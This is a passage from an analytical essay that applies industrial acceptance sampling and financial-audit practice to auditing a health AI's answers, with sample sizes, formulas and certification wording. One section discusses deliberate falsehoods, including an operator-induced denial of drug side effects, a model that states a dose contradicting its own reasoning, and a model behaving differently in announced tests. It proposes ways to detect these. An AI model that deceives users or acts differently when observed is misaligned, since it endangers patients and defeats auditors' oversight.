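The 2026 edition of ISO's standard also lets some lots through without inspection. ISO already had a separate standard for this in 2005, but the new edition makes it part of the switching rules. Under ISO's final draft, a supplier can qualify once ten lots in a row have met the criteria. The inspector then checks two lots in five, chosen at random. Ten passes aren't enough by themselves, because the procedure is for good products from suppliers with a satisfactory quality assurance system.

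If the health log qualified, the physician's work would fall from 67 hours a week to an average of 27. But if the share of bad answers then rose to 3%, a given week would have only a 22% chance of failing, because the auditor would skip most weeks.

Skipping lots makes sense when an inspector has to travel to a warehouse. An auditor with access to a log can spread the same work evenly by grading 80 answers every week and failing any week with more than 3 bad ones. This plan also fails about 22% of weeks when 3% of answers are bad, and it rarely fails a week when 1% are bad. But if a serious fault makes 10% of answers bad, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching it in the first week, compared with 40% when skipping lots.

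ISO wants rejected lots to put pressure on producers. A valve maker feels that pressure because the buyer doesn't pay for rejected valves. An AI operator has usually been paid already, or charges nothing, so failing a week's audit costs it little unless a contract, a regulator or bad publicity adds a penalty.

Models also probably don't last long enough to build a record. Ten weekly lots take ten weeks, and ISO applies its scheme separately to each production process. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 split 47 days into five periods, so none of those configurations would have qualified.

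ISO's distinction between qualifying a producer and qualifying a product suggests a partial solution. The auditor could keep a long-term record of whether the operator supplies complete logs, reports its changes and fixes faults promptly. That record would carry over to a new model, but the record of error rates would start again, under normal inspection, with each new configuration.

### Repairing a rejected lot

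Many factories use rectifying inspection. The inspector samples each lot, and if a lot is rejected, somebody checks every unit in it and replaces the bad ones. ASTM (2021) also includes replacing any bad units found in the samples from accepted lots. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the share of units that are still bad afterward, averaged over all lots.

The formula follows from what happens to a lot of N units with a share p of bad ones. With probability $P_a$ the lot passes, and the N − n units outside the sample still contain about p(N − n) bad ones. Otherwise the lot fails, and after repair it contains none. Dividing the average number left by N gives

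$$AOQ=P_a\times p\times\frac{N-n}{N}$$

For the health log at 3% bad answers, this is 0.446 × 0.03 × 0.98, or 1.3%.

| Bad answers before inspection | Bad answers after repair, on average | Answers graded per week, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 362 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 2,306 |
| 3% | 1.3% | 5,632 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 9,343 |

A log that starts with a 5% error rate ends up with fewer errors, on average, than one that starts at 1%, because it nearly always fails and the physicians then check all of it. Whatever the starting rate, the average error rate after repair never exceeds about 1.6%, a ceiling called the average outgoing quality limit. This limit is a guarantee for a buyer who cares about the average valve rather than any particular lot.

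None of it protects someone who has already read a false answer. If 3% of the week's answers were bad, 3% of the answers users read were bad, whether the week later passed or failed. The 1.3% describes the archive after somebody has corrected it. It would be a fair measure for a library of prepared answers that nobody has seen yet, but publishing it for live conversations would be misleading.

### Substitutes for repair

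Suppose a week's answers fail the audit, and 300 of them are bad. Checking the other 9,800 answers would take a physician about 3,270 hours. A model that misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones would flag 434 answers, which a physician could read in 145 hours. The operator could then send corrections to the 240 people whose bad answers the model caught. If half of them saw the correction before acting on the advice, it would help 120 of the 300 people who received bad answers.

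Notices to users work better when the auditor knows what caused the errors. If the cause was an outdated dosing table, the operator can find and notify everyone whose answer used it. Telling all 10,000 users that some of last week's answers were wrong would give 9,700 people a reason to doubt good advice.

Withdrawing the configuration helps only future users. If the operator returns to an older version with 1% bad answers, it prevents 200 bad answers a week. The auditor's speed matters because users receive another 300 bad answers for every week of grading before the verdict. Withdrawal can do harm if the older version is worse than people remember, so the auditor should have a recent sample from that version before recommending the switch.

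The operator could instead stop the system from answering questions on the subject that produces most of the bad answers. Suppose 1,000 of the week's answers concern medicines and 200 of those are bad, while the other 9,000 include 100 bad ones. Without the medicines, the error rate falls from 3% to 1.1%, and the log would pass the 200-answer plan 97% of the time, but users would lose 800 good answers about medicines. A failed sample may also contain only six bad answers, and six answers will often share a subject by chance, so the auditor should confirm the pattern with a fresh sample before relying on it.

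Checking answers before release is the only substitute that restores the factory's order, with inspection before delivery. If physicians checked every answer, the work would take about 3,330 hours a week, or 83 full-time physicians, and every user would wait at least 20 minutes. If the same imperfect model filtered the answers first, physicians would again read 434 of them in 145 hours, but before the users did. This would stop 240 bad answers, while correction notices helped 120 people for the same amount of work. The 194 people whose good answers the model wrongly flagged would have to wait.

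Of these options, filtering before release seems best for dangerous subjects, provided the auditor has measured how many of the system's own errors the filter misses. Notices are still necessary for the errors it misses.

### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

Live answers arrive one at a time, and dividing them by week is arbitrary. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan for production that doesn't come in lots. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how the plan works on a factory belt. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction of them. As soon as one of those is bad, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

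Let the set number be 100 and the fraction 1 in 20, with a share p of bad answers and q = 1 − p. Write $u_i$ for the average number of answers the inspector must check to get i good ones in a row. Extending a run from i − 1 to i takes one more check, and with probability p that check finds a bad answer and the count starts again. So $u_i=u_{i-1}+1+pu_i$, which rearranges to $u_i=(u_{i-1}+1)/q$. Starting from $u_0=0$, this gives

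$$u_i=\frac1q+\frac1{q^2}+\cdots+\frac1{q^i}=\frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}$$

With 1% bad answers and i = 100, the inspector checks 173 answers on average before sampling begins. While sampling, the inspector checks one answer in 20 and finds one bad answer per hundred checks, so about 2,000 answers go by before full checking resumes. The share of all output that the inspector checks is therefore

$$\frac{173+100}{173+2{,}000}=0.126$$

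or about 13%.

| True share of bad answers | Share checked | Bad answers that reach users | Physician hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.09% | 183 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% | 419 |
| 2% | 28% | 1.4% | 947 |
| 3% | 53% | 1.4% | 1,751 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 2,996 |

The third column assumes that the operator holds each answer selected for checking until the physician approves or corrects it. Mayureesawan found by simulation that the formulas are very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items, so they should hold for a week of 10,000 answers.

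If the error rate jumps to 3% while the inspector is sampling, full checking resumes after an average of 667 answers, less than half a day's traffic. But at a steady 1% error rate, full checking also resumes several times a week, so a single return to it is weak evidence that the error rate has risen. Hryniewicz argues in *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes* that these plans need modification before they become a standard, including better ways to signal that a process has deteriorated. For the health service, the length of each period of full checking would be a useful signal, because it averages 173 answers at a 1% error rate, 668 at 3% and 3,358 at 5%.

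Grading errors matter more here than they did for weekly samples. Suppose 1% of answers are bad. If the physician misses 20% of the bad answers and marks 2% of the good ones as bad, the share of answers checked rises from 13% to 47%, mostly because of the false alarms.

The service also answers roughly one question a minute, around the clock, so full checking would require 20 physicians at once. Dodge's plan is more realistic for a single subject with less traffic, or with a fast model as the first checker. It would still be a poor choice for answers about potentially fatal doses, since 19 of 20 answers go unchecked during sampling.

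### What auditors do after a bad result

Financial auditors usually respond to unexpectedly bad results in a sample by looking for more evidence. If errors in an account are larger or more frequent than expected, the PCAOB tells auditors to reconsider their assessment of the company's controls and any other tests based on that assessment. For instance, many errors in the recorded amounts customers owe may mean that the controls over sales are weaker than the auditor thought.

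An auditor of health answers can likewise extend the test, if the auditor wrote the rule for doing so before grading began. The auditor can also look for a compensating control, a second safeguard that catches the same errors. Suppose the system skips its drug reference in 8% of answers about doses, when the auditor had tolerated 5%. If a separate dose filter misses at most 5% of those answers, no more than 0.4% of all dose answers get past both safeguards. The auditor has to test the filter on answers where the system skipped the reference, since the two safeguards may fail together.

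Changing the opinion is the last resort. Auditors have more choices than an inspector, who can only accept or reject. They can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem. They can also give an adverse opinion if the errors affect the accounts as a whole, or disclaim an opinion if they couldn't get enough evidence. All three would be useful for auditing an AI's answers. An auditor could approve a week's answers except for those about medicines, report that falsehoods occurred throughout, or decline to give a verdict because the log had gaps.

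### Errors that look deliberate

Under PCAOB rules, fraud calls for a wider inquiry than a mistake, whether the auditor finds it in the accounts or in a test of controls. The standard doesn't include a reason, but the likely one is that sampling formulas rely on bad items looking bad on inspection, and somebody committing fraud tries to make them look good. For example, a manager at one company might forget to sign one approval in a sample of 60 payments, while somebody at another company forges a manager's signature on one payment in a sample of the same size. The deviation rate is 1.7% in both samples. At the first company, the other 59 signatures are good evidence that the control usually works. At the second, some of them may also be forged, and the auditor can no longer trust other documents that the forger handled.

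When an AI system states falsehoods, the auditor should first suspect the operator. If the operator used the system prompt to make the system deny that a sponsor's drug has side effects, the resulting falsehoods are deliberate in the ordinary sense, and the auditor can say so without a theory of machine belief. An outsider could also have planted false pages for the system to find.

A falsehood that seems to originate in the model is harder to judge. Suppose the log shows that the system retrieved the correct maximum dose, noted it in its written reasoning, and then gave the user a higher one. This may be a slip, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer. A better test is whether the falsehood appears selectively. The auditor could ask the question 50 times with the sponsor's brand name and 50 times without it. If 20 answers with the brand name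 are false and only one without it is, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, although a bad source about the brand could also cause it.

The auditor can act before settling intent. A selective falsehood should never count as one of the five bad answers that the plan allows. The auditor should withhold the verdict, search the whole log for the same pattern, and recheck evidence that depended on the suspected party. If the operator is the suspect, this evidence includes the log, the record of changes and the operator's own test results. If the model is the suspect, it includes any grading done by the model or a close relative, and any announced test in which the model could have behaved differently. Earlier passes may need rechecking for the same reasons.

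### What the verdict should say

Inspectors, financial auditors and laboratory regulators make different promises when they approve something.

| | Acceptance | Audit opinion | Laboratory certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One lot | Accounts for a stated period | A laboratory's continuing work |
| What it tells the reader | The sample contained no more than the allowed number of bad units | The auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement | The laboratory met the requirements and may perform the tests listed |
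| What it doesn't promise | That the rest of the lot is good | That every figure is right | That every result will be right |
| After a bad result | The lot fails | The auditor may qualify the opinion | The regulator may restrict or suspend the certificate |

Acceptance is the narrowest of these outcomes. The Department of Defense said that words such as "accept" in its standard refer only to the contractor's use of the sampling plans, and don't mean that the government agrees to accept any product, which depends on the contract. A headline such as "health AI accepted under Z1.4" would therefore imply more than even the military meant by the word.

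For a past week, the operator could publish this statement: "An independent physician graded 630 of the week's 10,000 answers, chosen at random, and found two with major falsehoods. If 1% of all the answers had contained major falsehoods, there would have been at most a 5% chance of finding two or fewer in the sample." This is less impressive than "99% truthful", but the sample supports it. The statement should also give the physician's measured error rates and the number of answers that the auditor couldn't sample.

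It is better to certify a configuration than a week's log, because users want to know about the next answer. The certificate would need to name the configuration and the approved subjects, give an expiry date, and lapse when the operator makes a significant change. Users may still trust individual answers more than they should when they see the word "certified", which is a reason to reserve the word for systems under continuing tests.

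### Submitting small variations until one passes

Under the Department of Defense's military standard, a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting a lot, because only the lot's first inspection counts in the switching rules and in the supplier's average error rate. An AI operator can get around such a rule by changing a sentence in the system prompt and presenting the result as a new configuration that is due its own first inspection.

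Under the plan that grades 630 answers and allows two bad ones, a configuration with 1% bad answers passes 5% of the time. If the operator submits 20 configurations that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This is a bigger risk in AI audits than in factory inspections, because an operator can write 20 prompts in an afternoon, while building 20 production lines for this purpose would be impractical.

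The expense of grading does something to discourage repeated attempts. Grading twenty attempts would take a physician 4,200 hours, and an operator that had to pay for them would probably fix the system instead. However, an operator can privately test hundreds of versions with a cheap model grader and submit only the best. Some of those versions will look good because the model grader misses their errors, so the official audit should use different graders and new questions.

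The auditor accounts for repeated official attempts by halving the allowed risk of a wrong pass after each failure. The allowed risk is 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, which adds up to no more than 5% however many versions the operator submits.

| Attempt | Allowed risk | Answers to grade, with up to 2 bad |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 723 |
| Second | 1.25% | 813 |
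| Third | 0.625% | 900 |

The extra grading is modest, and an operator that has fixed its system can still pass. If 0.1% of its answers are bad, it passes the third test about 94% of the time.

The auditor also has to decide when a version is different enough to start again. By default, the auditor could reasonably count a version's failures against the next one until the operator explains what caused them and shows that the change removed the cause. Correcting only the answers that failed doesn't show this. If the system misread "mcg" in answers about thyroid tablets, the auditor should also ask about folic acid and vitamin D. The operator should also have to publish the number of attempts, because a pass on the first attempt is stronger evidence than a pass on the twentieth.
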